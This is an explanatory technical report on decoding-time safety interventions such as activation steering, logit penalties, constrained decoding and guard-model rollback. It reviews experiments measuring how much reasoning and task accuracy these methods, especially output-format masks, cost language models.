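# What decoding-time safety interventions cost in reasoning and task performance

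## What are decoding-time safety interventions, and how is their cost measured?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a large body of writing. Most developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A decoding-time safety intervention acts while the model is producing an answer, without changing the weights. It may forbid certain words, make them less likely, shift the model's internal state, or use a second model to check the text as it appears. The model produces arithmetic, proofs and computer code through the same process, so an intervention that makes it safer can also make it worse at harmless tasks.

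### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary usually contains ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). Each token in the text so far becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B) that each add a correction to it. The intermediate lists are the model's activations, and the running total that the layers add to is the residual stream.

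From the last layer's activations the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here A. Sampling picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises A's probability to about 87 percent, while high temperatures make the three probabilities more equal.

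The chosen token then joins the text, and the computation runs again for the next one, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. Each token becomes part of the input for all later tokens. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. An error in the third line of the trace is still part of the input when the model writes the tenth.

### Four places to intervene

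Activation steering acts earliest in the pass, inside the layers. In a common version, contrastive activation addition, the developer collects pairs of opposed answers to the same prompts, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite, and averages the difference between the activations they produce. The result is a steering vector $v$. During generation the developer adds a multiple of it to the residual stream $x$ at some layer:

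$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative value reverses its direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) lists honesty, harmlessness and refusal among the properties that earlier researchers controlled this way. A typical safety use is to make a model more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

A logit penalty acts one step later, on the scores. Subtracting an amount $b$ from a token's logit multiplies its odds against the other tokens by $e^{-b}$. In the three-token example, a penalty of 2 on A cuts its share from 67 to 21 percent, so A is unlikely but still possible. OpenAI lets developers on supported models set a bias between −100 and 100 for each token, and a bias of −100 usually blocks the token. The makers of the text-adventure game AI Dungeon use logit bias to let players ban words from their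 stories, as they describe in *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*. The same post shows how this can go wrong. GPT-3 was asked for the capital of France with the tokens that spell "Paris" penalized, and it answered that France is a country.

Constrained decoding goes further and sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero. At each step a checking program tests every token in the vocabulary against the text so far and returns a mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which tokens may come next; *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) sets the procedure out in this form. The decoder multiplies the probabilities by the mask and rescales what is left. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rule as

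$$p_C(v) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \text{ allowed}]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{u \text{ allowed}} p(u)$$

With A forbidden, the probability of B rises to 73 percent and that of C to 27. *CRANE* (2025) gives two uses for such constraints, which are keeping harmful words out of the output and making the output follow the grammar of a format such as JSON, a standard data format that other software can read. The second use also matters for safety because a program that receives the output may act on it. The constraint guarantees only that the decoder can't emit what is forbidden, so a correctly formatted output can still contain a wrong answer.

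Guided generation covers the methods that judge continuations with something outside the model's own next-token scores. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, define it by a guidance function that adjusts the model's probabilities according to some condition. One form mixes in a smaller model trained for safety. If $p_b$ is the base model's probability for a token and $p_e$ the expert's, the mixture is

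$$p = p_b + \alpha\,(p_e - p_b)$$

so an expert that gives A only 7 percent, at $\alpha = 0.5$, brings A down from 67 to 37. Another form estimates how safe the answer will turn out if it continues with a given token, and samples only from tokens above a threshold, as in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026). A third waits for text to appear. In the system that Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, built, a guard model reads the answer in progress, and if the answer starts to turn into, say, bomb-making instructions, the system deletes the last few dozen tokens before the user sees them and generates that stretch again.

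The terms "constrained decoding" and "guided decoding" overlap in the literature. Wang and colleagues classify some constrained decoding as guided decoding, and other authors use "guided generation" as a synonym for masking. The distinction matters for cost because a grammar check tests only form, while a guard model or reward score evaluates content and can be wrong about it.

### Why developers use them

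The main attraction of decoding-time interventions is that they don't require retraining the model. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, point out that safety training needs large, carefully chosen sets of human preferences, and that developers typically have to repeat it for each model or checkpoint. Safety training can also lower reasoning scores. A steering vector usually needs less data than fine-tuning and, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), takes few resources to apply. Developers can also strengthen the intervention for a children's product, weaken it for a security researcher, or remove it if it causes problems.

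Shen and colleagues note that many of these methods still need separate preparation for each target model, such as a new set of safety vectors. Masking or penalizing single tokens is also complicated by spelling variants. A leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens, so banning a word requires banning all its variants.

### What counts as a capability cost

Capability cost is the accuracy a model loses on harmless tasks when an intervention is on. People confuse it with at least three other kinds of damage.

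Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. It differs from a loss of ability, because a model that declines to explain how to kill a stalled computer process may still be able to explain it. Shen and colleagues measure the two separately by scoring their method for harmful answers, for usefulness (including mathematics problems), and for wrongly refused requests. The separation is imperfect because a benchmark normally marks a refusal as a wrong answer. If an intervention makes a model decline a chemistry question, the refusal counts as a loss of chemistry ability, and you have to read the answers to distinguish the two.

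Loss of calibration means that the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right, which can happen even when its accuracy stays the same. Extra compute takes time and money. An expert model adds its own pass for every token it scores, and a rollback system discards text it has already generated. Hu and colleagues measure the delay in waiting tokens, which are tokens the system generates while the user sees nothing new. With their best method, the delay averaged 57 waiting tokens per answer.

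Steering can also change behaviours it was not meant to affect. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tracked 67 behaviours in three models and found that such side effects were common. These changes may matter a good deal for safety even when they don't reduce accuracy.

### The paired measure

The simplest sound way to measure capability cost is to give the same model the same problems twice, with the intervention off and then on, and subtract. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gives this a formula. For a model $m$, a task $t$, a baseline $b$ and a constrained mode $c$,

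$$\text{Tax}(m,t,c;b) = \max\big(0,\ \text{Acc}(m,t,b) - \text{Acc}(m,t,c)\big)$$

Ray devised the tax to measure how much accuracy models lose under output constraints, and found a substantial loss in small models, but the measure is not specific to such constraints. Testing both conditions on the same problems removes one source of noise, because neither can get an easier set by chance. Ray also gives a normalised form, which divides the tax by the baseline accuracy. The choice of form affects how large a loss appears. A fall from 90 to 80 percent and a fall from 20 to 10 percent are both ten points, but the first model has lost a ninth of its correct answers and the second has lost half.

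Taking the maximum with zero makes a model that improved under the constraint look unchanged in a table of taxes. Ray clips deliberately and reports improvements separately as gains. One of Ray's three main models, SmolLM2-1.7B, improved because its unconstrained baseline was weak, and its tax is listed as 0.0. Clipping also biases averages upward. The mean of the three clipped taxes is 10.6 points, whereas accuracy over the same three models fell by 8.7 points. The signed difference is safer to compare across experiments.

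### What has to stand beside a cost figure

Whether a two-point loss in performance is acceptable depends on how much the intervention changes the target behaviour, since an intervention that does nothing loses nothing. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) first sets an allowed loss on three general tests, then chooses the steering strength within that budget that changes the target behaviour most. With a budget of one percentage point, the best permitted strength was zero in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. Some of those zeros reflect caution, since Raj required the pessimistic end of the error range to stay within budget. Even so, all 32 could accurately be reported as losing less than one point, although a strength of zero means no steering was applied.

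The measured cost depends just as much on how strongly the intervention is applied. Hu and colleagues tested a form of contrastive decoding that subtracts the logits of a deliberately unsafe model, scaled by a coefficient, from those of the model in use. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 lowered the share of harmful answers from 12.28 to 6.55 percent, but a quality score on answers that had needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to almost zero. Two papers could reach opposite conclusions about the same method if one reported only a low setting and the other only the highest. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore plot side effects against the intended effect over a range of strengths, and find that the two generally rise together.

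Steering coefficients from different experiments can't be compared directly, because activations differ in size between layers and between models. A coefficient of 1 may be a small change relative to the activations in one model and a large one in another. Raj reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer, which at least puts steering strength on a common scale.

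The measured effect also depends on the baseline. Suppose one run asks a model to reason freely and another asks for JSON and enforces it with a mask. The runs differ in prompt, output format and decoding, and any of these could cause a drop in accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues insist on the same prompt and expected format in both runs, so that only the mask changes. A test of this kind, with the scoring also held fixed, is a matched comparison. It is the right way to find out what an intervention does, but it can understate the accuracy a developer loses, because someone who needs JSON also has to accept any loss caused by the format itself.

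### The tests that recur

A handful of benchmarks supply most of the published figures:

- GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems that take several steps.
- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions across a wide range of academic subjects.
- GPQA asks graduate-level science questions, also multiple choice, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web.
- AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, with whole-number answers.
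- IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count.
- XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous.
- Pass@1 is a score used in coding tests: the share of problems for which a single attempt by the model passes the checks.

High scores on easier tests can hide a loss. Suppose, roughly, that a solution fails if any one step fails, and that an intervention lowers the reliability of each step from 99.5 to 99 percent. On a five-step word problem, accuracy falls from 97.5 to about 95 percent, which is hard to tell from noise on a small test. On a hundred-step problem, it falls from 61 to 37 percent. Real models sometimes catch their own mistakes, so the actual drop will be smaller, but strong current models answer nearly all of GSM8K correctly and can become less reliable with little change in their scores. To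 make differences easier to detect, Nguyen and colleagues added AIME 2026 and lengthened an older puzzle, joining the last letters of a list of names, from four names to eight.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss harm to performance, because a model can often answer with a single letter, which leaves the intervention almost no text to disturb. This may partly explain one of Raj's findings. Steering settings chosen to lose no more than three points on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, of science and common sense, lost an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its working. However, the GSM8K sample had only 64 questions, so each question was worth more than 1.5 points, and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 conditions.

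## Can masking forbidden tokens make a model less accurate?

A theorem about constrained decoding guarantees that masking can't make the correct answer less likely if the mask permits that answer and the prompt, the reasoning and the required format stay the same. But developers can break these conditions without noticing. The theorem also compares masking only with doing nothing, not with other ways to enforce the same constraint.

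### The masking rule

At each step, constrained decoding zeroes the forbidden tokens and rescales the rest. The checking program allows a token if at least one valid output begins with the text so far plus that token. In practice the decoder sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity, a recipe that Koo, Liu and He (2024) describe in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*. The effect on accuracy depends on the divisor used in the rescaling. If $s_{<t}$ is the text before step $t$ and $V_C(s_{<t})$ is the set of allowed tokens, the divisor is

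$$Z_t = \sum_{v \in V_C(s_{<t})} P(v \mid s_{<t})$$

Masking sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and divides the probability of each allowed token by $Z_t$, the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens at step $t$. If $Z_t$ is 20 percent, each allowed token becomes five times as likely. Each step has its own allowed set and $Z_t$.

The check shows only that a valid ending exists. It doesn't measure how likely the model is to write one, which leads to one of masking's main faults.

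### Why masking does no harm when everything else is fixed

Nguyen and colleagues prove the theorem by following the correct answer token by token. They take a prompt $x$ and a finished reasoning trace $R$, and let the mask act only on the final answer. Without a mask, the probability of the correct answer $Y^*$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens. If the mask permits all of those tokens, the masking rule divides each factor by the allowed mass at that step:

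$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{Z_1^* Z_2^* \cdots Z_T^*} \;\geq\; P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

Each $Z_t^*$ is above zero, since otherwise the decoder would have no token to choose, and at most one, so dividing by it never lowers the probability. Suppose the correct answer is the digit 7, and the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6, other digits 0.2 and the word "seven" 0.2. A mask that permits only digits has an allowed mass of 0.8, so the probability of 7 rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This increase is not evidence that 7 is right, which matters if the probability is used as a measure of confidence.

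Masking strictly improves accuracy only if, at some step on the way to the correct answer, it forbids a token that the model might otherwise have picked, so a model that already follows the format perfectly gains nothing.

The proof assumes the decoder samples, but the result also holds for greedy decoding, for a simpler reason. If the most probable tokens at each step form the correct answer and the mask permits them, they remain the most probable after masking, so the decoder still produces that answer.

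### Where the conditions fail

The theorem assumes that the mask permits the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues consider this easy to arrange, since a developer can let the answer field hold any string. But their tests also show how the assumption can fail, because models sometimes wrapped a JSON answer in a Markdown code fence, the marks that make a chat window display text as code. A mask that allows only a bare JSON object blocks such an answer at its first token. Nguyen and colleagues score fenced answers as wrong, so the theorem still holds. If a developer's software accepts fenced answers, however, the mask removes correct outputs.

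A mask can also be narrower than the format it is supposed to enforce. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six masking systems on nearly ten thousand real JSON schemas, which are formal descriptions of what a JSON object may contain. The best system supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The paper says a mask has "true coverage" if it permits exactly what the schema permits, and notes that this can't be measured directly because a schema can admit infinitely many outputs. A system may therefore reject some valid outputs without its user ever finding out. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) likewise ties a mask's effect on program code to how well the mask matches the target language.

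Safety masks may break the assumption by design. For example, if the word "kill" is banned, a model can't give the standard answer to a harmless question about ending a stalled computer process, which is to use the `kill` command.

The theorem also holds only if the reasoning stays fixed, so it doesn't apply as stated when the mask also covers the reasoning trace. For that case, Nguyen and colleagues look at which combinations of trace and answer remain possible. A constraint that removes every good trace along with the correct answer reduces accuracy to zero. One that leaves only good traces and correct answers makes the model right every time, but writing it would normally require knowing the solution in advance. Practical constraints tend to remove some good and some bad traces, and the mathematics then doesn't determine whether accuracy rises or falls.

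Suppose a model starts half its solutions with algebra, which always works, and half with a guess, which works one time in five. Its accuracy is 60 percent. Using a mask to forbid the algebraic opening lowers its accuracy to 20 percent, while forbidding the guess raises it to 100 percent. If a constraint removed only bad traces, the original argument would still hold, because every good trace would be at least as likely as before.

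### Masking compared with retrying

The obvious alternative to masking is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely, discards any invalid output, and tries again until the output is valid. This is a stronger baseline for judging masking than no intervention.

Say a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and both are allowed. Valid continuations have a total probability of only 0.1 after A, compared with 0.9 after B. Among valid outputs, only those that start with B are correct.

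| Method | Valid but wrong (A) | Valid and right (B) | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Masking | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Discard and retry | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 |

Masking raises accuracy from 36 to 40 percent, as the theorem guarantees, while retrying with the same model and constraint raises it to 86 percent.

The gap arises because the two methods divide by different amounts. Retrying divides the probabilities of both valid outcomes by 0.42, the overall chance of a valid output, so the right answer remains six times as likely as the wrong one. Masking divides each outcome's probability by the probability of allowed tokens along its own path. The wrong answer rises from 0.06 to 0.6 because it is divided by 0.1, while the right answer rises only from 0.36 to 0.4 because it is divided by 0.9. Masking therefore gives the largest boost to the openings that the model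 was least likely to complete validly.

This distortion doesn't always lower accuracy. If A had led to the right answer, masking would have produced that answer 60 percent of the time and retrying only 14 percent. Masking lowers accuracy when the openings that a model can finish validly are also the ones that lead to right answers. That is probably the case for a competent model on a familiar format, but it isn't guaranteed.

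Retrying takes about 2.4 attempts on average in this example. If only one output in a thousand is valid, it takes a thousand, so developers mask instead. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces wasted attempts by ruling out beginnings that earlier attempts showed to be invalid.

### Correcting the distortion

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) formally stated the problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produces about 90 percent of the time when unconstrained. They then applied a mask that permits only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30 percent. About half the time the model started with 0, and from there the mask forced it to write 00000. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the 90 percent includes strings of any length, many of them invalid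 under the mask, and the prompt had not asked for five digits.

What Park and colleagues want is the distribution that retrying would produce, without the retries. They show that the correct probability for the next token is

$$Q(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \propto P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \cdot c(w_{\leq i})$$

where $c$, the expected future grammaticality, is the chance that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued from there without a mask. In the A/B example $c$ is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, and the formula gives B its 86 percent at the first step. Ordinary masking in effect replaces every $c$ above zero with 1.

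Nobody can compute $c$ exactly for a real model, since that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it by repeated sampling. It starts as ordinary masking, records how much probability the model gave to forbidden tokens on each attempt, and lowers its estimate of $c$ for the beginnings that led to them. The estimates converge on the true values slowly, and some had barely changed after 2,000 samples per problem with Mistral-7B.

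The effect on correctness was mixed. On one string-manipulation problem, ASAp wrote a correct program in 1,588 of 2,000 samples and masking in 12. On another, masking wrote 363 correct programs and ASAp 69. Some of this reflects ASAp's slow convergence, and some may be the reversal in the A/B example, where the distortion happens to favour the right answer.

Later methods are designed to produce estimates with less computation. The method in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) generates several outputs in parallel and uses the allowed mass as a running score. Suppose six of ten partial outputs start with A and four with B. At the next step, each A scores 0.1 and each B scores 0.9. The program then redraws the ten in proportion to their scores, so that B makes up about 86 percent of them on average.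 This procedure, called sequential Monte Carlo, approaches the right distribution as the number of parallel outputs grows, but more outputs require more computation.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, use 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to train a small program that predicts $c$ from the state of the grammar checker. The program then adjusts the logits of the allowed tokens during generation. The versions that used the checker's full state reduced the distance from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of the distance under masking. They took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The distance is measured from the model's own output probabilities, so reducing it helps little when the model gives bad outputs high probability.

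Masking can also leave the output unfinished. A decoder writing JSON may keep opening braces, each of them legal, and run out of tokens before closing them. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) avoid this by forbidding any token that leaves no valid ending within the remaining length. To their knowledge, the common masking systems, including OpenAI's, don't guarantee that the output will reach a valid ending within the token limit.

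### Tokens that cross boundaries

Grammars and language models divide text in different places. In Koo and colleagues' example, the function call `foo(x="bar")`, a programming language treats the equals sign and the quoted word as separate units, but a model may use a single token, `="`, for the equals sign and the opening quotation mark. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the main source of complexity in building masks that enforce a grammar.

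A crude mask allows only tokens that fit inside one unit of the grammar. The model can still write the same text, but only with smaller tokens in combinations it would rarely produce, and these become part of the input for every later token. The theorem does not cover this case because it concerns sequences of tokens, and the mask forbids the sequence the model would have written, even though the text is valid.

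Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, tested masking on 400 GSM8K problems, with the working and answer in JSON. Mistral 7B solved 41.5 percent without a mask, 30.8 percent with a crude mask, and 41.8 percent with a mask that permitted every token consistent with the grammar, including tokens that span several grammar units. The first and last scores differ by about one question, but the drop to 30.8 percent is far too large to be noise. A partial fix, which let tokens run slightly further past a unit boundary, lowered the score to 10 percent. Llama-2 13B fell from 15.5 percent to zero under the crude mask. Without the spanning tokens, it couldn't write a list of more than one object, which the format required for the working.

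Templates cause a related problem. Some systems save time by inserting the fixed parts of a format themselves, so that the model fills in only the blanks, but they may split the inserted text into tokens the model wouldn't have used. Mistral scored 34.5 percent on the same problems with one such system. A loss measured under "constrained decoding" may therefore come from the software that applies the mask rather than from the constraint.

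### Where masks serve safety

A mask is a poor way to ban a subject, because it acts on strings and people can express most ideas in more than one way. In a small test with film reviews, Nguyen and colleagues told four models to answer "Positive" or "Negative" but permitted only ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points but stayed above 75 percent. They consider this promising for content filters, since the models could still give the intended answer without the banned words. But it is a weakness in a filter meant to stop a dangerous message, because the message may get through in different words.

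Masks suit tool calls much better. An AI agent acts by writing short commands that other software carries out, and a developer can list the permitted ones exactly. For example, a mask might let a customer-service agent write only commands that look up orders or issue refunds below a fixed amount. No prompt can get a forbidden command through a correctly built mask. Koo and colleagues' system can also force a field to copy its contents from a given text, such as the user's message, so that the agent can't invent an order number. The agent could still use a permitted command to refund the wrong customer.

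This distortion can also turn a harmless mistake into a destructive action that the mask permits. Suppose the list of allowed actions includes `delete_account` but not `delete_draft`. The model begins with `delete_` and puts nearly all its probability on `draft`. The mask forbids `draft`, so the model can only finish the command with `account`.

A low allowed mass, meaning that the model puts little probability on permitted tokens, is a sign that it has reached a dead end. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model that has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" has not yet broken the rule, but it puts almost none of its probability on tokens that could legally come next. A decoder that computes a mask over the whole vocabulary can calculate the allowed mass at every step, so a developer could have it return an error instead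 of completing a command when the allowed mass drops too low.

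## How much accuracy do output constraints cost in experiments?

Published accuracy losses from output constraints range from zero to more than sixty points. Most of that variation comes from differences between the experiments, especially in whether the model could still write out its working and how the experimenters scored badly formatted answers. Nearly all of these studies test formats such as JSON rather than safety rules. They are good evidence about the effects of masking itself, but a rule against dangerous content could reduce accuracy more or less than a formatting rule does.

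### The 2024 dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the argument over whether output constraints reduce accuracy. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on reasoning and classification tasks, and compared prose answers with answers in JSON and two similar formats. When the prompt asked for JSON with set fields, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.7 to 48.9 percent on GSM8K, and from 70.1 to 28.0 percent on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of four names. They also tried JSON mode, a setting that makes the serving software return JSON. In that mode, Llama scored 7.6 percent on the last-letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo 1.8 percent and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.7 percent.

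At least for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the collapse came from the order of the output fields. Tam and colleagues found that every one of its JSON-mode answers to the puzzle put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. Because a model writes from left to right, the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

Their own figures also cast doubt on the mask as the main cause. On GSM8K, Llama scored 65.4 percent in JSON mode, where software enforced the format, and only 48.9 percent when the prompt asked for JSON, though the prompts also differed in other ways. Small changes in wording had large effects. Claude 3 Haiku averaged 23.4 percent on GSM8K when the prompt specified the JSON fields, with a standard deviation of 23 points across nine wordings. When the prompt asked for JSON without listing fields, it averaged 87.0 percent, slightly better than in prose.

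JSON often helped with classification. Gemini's accuracy at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses rose from 41.6 percent in prose to 84.9 percent in JSON mode. Losses on reasoning tasks were much smaller or absent with the newer GPT-4o mini and a stricter system that guarantees the requested fields. Accuracy fell from 94.6 to 91.7 percent on GSM8K and rose from 83.1 to 86.1 percent on the last-letter puzzle.

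Kurt replied in November 2024 with *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a firm that promotes constrained decoding. Kurt mainly objected that the prose and JSON runs used different prompts. One recorded JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt wrote a prompt that showed Llama the fields and a worked example, then ran it with and without the mask. Accuracy on the last-letter puzzle was 77 percent with the mask and 73 percent without it.

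The gain amounts to six more correct answers on a 150-question test. The mask also limited the answer to four capital letters, which hints at the answer as well as setting its format. The result is good evidence against a large loss from masking and weak evidence for a gain.

Kurt also found that changing the scoring method could shift measured accuracy by more than most of the disputed effects. Tam and colleagues had used a second model to extract the final answer from each response. On one set of their recorded prose answers, accuracy was 57 percent with that method, 35 percent with a strict text pattern, and 61 percent with a more flexible set of patterns.

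Geng and colleagues then reused Kurt's prompts to test Llama 3.1 8B with four masking systems. None of them lowered accuracy on any of three reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, the model scored 80.1 percent without a mask and between 81.6 and 83.8 percent with one. The masking systems differed from each other by up to 2.2 points, about as much as they differed from the unmasked model.

### Separating the prompt from the mask

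Asking for JSON in the prompt may change how a model reasons even when no mask enforces the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of the request separately from that of the mask by running the same format-requesting prompt with the mask off and on. It tested six open-weight and four commercial models on GPQA, logic puzzles and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, using JSON and three other formats.

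Among the open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points and the mask lowered it by another 1.6, so the request accounted for about 70 percent of the loss. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically clear effect, only three showed harm from the mask alone.

The effect was larger than average in mathematics. On MATH-500, requesting JSON lowered the six open-weight models' accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 4.3. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points from the request and another 10.9 from the mask. Lee and colleagues conclude that the mask adds little, which is fair for their results as a whole but not for JSON on MATH-500.

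The request for a format probably lowers accuracy by shortening the model's reasoning. In 71 percent of cases a model's formatted answer was shorter than its prose answer to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction. The pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask. This is a correlation, but it fits GPT-3.5 Turbo's results when it put its answer first.

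The newer commercial models mostly kept their accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost none on average, with or without a JSON mask. GPT-5.4-nano also lost little when it was only asked to use a format, but its MATH-500 score fell by 59.4 points when a mask enforced XML, another data format, compared with 2.7 points from the request alone. Under the XML mask, it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. With a JSON mask, it did slightly better than in prose. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for enforced JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other formats. The XML mask itself caused most of the loss, which the no-harm theorem allows because the mask covered the reasoning as well as the answer.

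A month earlier, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) had run a similar experiment on MATH-500 and reached the opposite conclusion in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. They found that the request lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points and the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Experiment | Prose | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
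|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of six open-weight models | 61.5 | 57.3 | 55.7 |
| Reddy and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 |
| Reddy and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| Reddy and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

The most likely explanation is that the two groups enforced different objects. Lee's JSON has a reasoning field before the answer field, while Reddy and colleagues' worked example has only an answer field. In that example, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. Under the mask it answers 27, which is the result of the first step, dividing both sides by 3. The correct answer is 14. If the MATH-500 runs used the same kind of object, the mask kept the model from writing out its working. Without the mask, the model could ignore the requested format and reason anyway.

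Reddy and colleagues have a different explanation. A model that would naturally begin "The answer is" gives very little probability to an opening brace, so the mask forces it into unlikely output from the first token, and the distortion accumulates. This may contribute, but the models in Lee's experiment had to write the same braces and lost far less accuracy.

### Small models and the calendar test

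Ray also used an object with only an answer field, and tested three models small enough to run on a phone (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) on 1,000 synthetic problems each. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 percent but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent.

More than half of the lost accuracy came from two-step arithmetic, where the models' scores fell from 32.2 to 5.3 percent. On two of the five kinds of problem, they scored almost zero with or without the mask. The baseline of 19.7 percent also includes right answers inside malformed JSON, which a program may be unable to read. The share of answers that were both right and usable fell only from 12.0 to 11.0 percent. For a developer whose software rejects invalid JSON, the mask therefore barely changed the number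 of successes, but it replaced outputs that the software would have rejected with wrong answers that it would accept.

In a smaller run with four models, Ray added a field for a short rationale. Accuracy was 31.5 percent when the prompt requested JSON, 26.8 percent with an enforced answer-only object, and 36.5 percent with an enforced object that included the rationale field. This run had only 20 problems of each kind per model, but its results are consistent with the comparison between Lee and Reddy.

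The calendar test is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into commands for a calendar program. It got 91.5 percent right when the prompt specified the format and 48.0 percent when a mask enforced it. Every output was valid in both conditions. In 102 of the 104 failures under the mask, only the meeting's duration was wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo produced a command for a 180-minute meeting.

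The mask must have forbidden some valid commands, or something else must have differed between the runs, because removing invalid tokens can't cause this loss by itself. The model outputs only the command, with no separate reasoning trace, so the no-harm theorem applies as long as the mask permits every valid command. Chance can't explain the loss either, since its 95 percent interval runs from 36 to 51 points.

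Masking software often fixes the order of the fields and the amount of white space, although JSON allows both to vary. Ray doesn't report whether either of these, or the number format, differed between the two conditions. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a mask forbids the comma in "89,000" and the model writes 890000 instead of 89000. That kind of error wouldn't obviously turn 30 into 180.

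The prompt is a more likely explanation. The template Ray prints for the task doesn't name the required fields. A model this small could hardly have guessed names such as `duration_minutes` correctly all 200 times, so the unmasked run probably had further instructions. If the masked run lacked them, the model would have had no access to the field names until the mask forced it to write them. Until someone rules this out, the test doesn't measure how much masking reduces accuracy.

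### Matched comparisons

Nguyen and colleagues removed such differences by running matched comparisons on ten models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. (An eleventh, with 32 billion, only extracted answers from the others' text.) On GSM8K, they tested nine of the models with three methods of producing the answer. Average accuracy was higher with the mask than without it in all 27 combinations of model and method.

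Much of this gain comes from the scoring, which counts badly formatted answers as wrong. When Gemma2-9B answered GSM8K questions in JSON, it scored 86.7 percent with a mask and zero without one, because almost none of its unmasked output passed the format check. Lee and colleagues searched malformed outputs for the answer, so a mask did not raise scores just by fixing the format. This difference in scoring probably explains much of why Lee's group reports a small loss and Nguyen's a consistent gain. Nguyen's score is more relevant to developers whose software reads the output, while Lee's is the better guide to whether masking damages reasoning.

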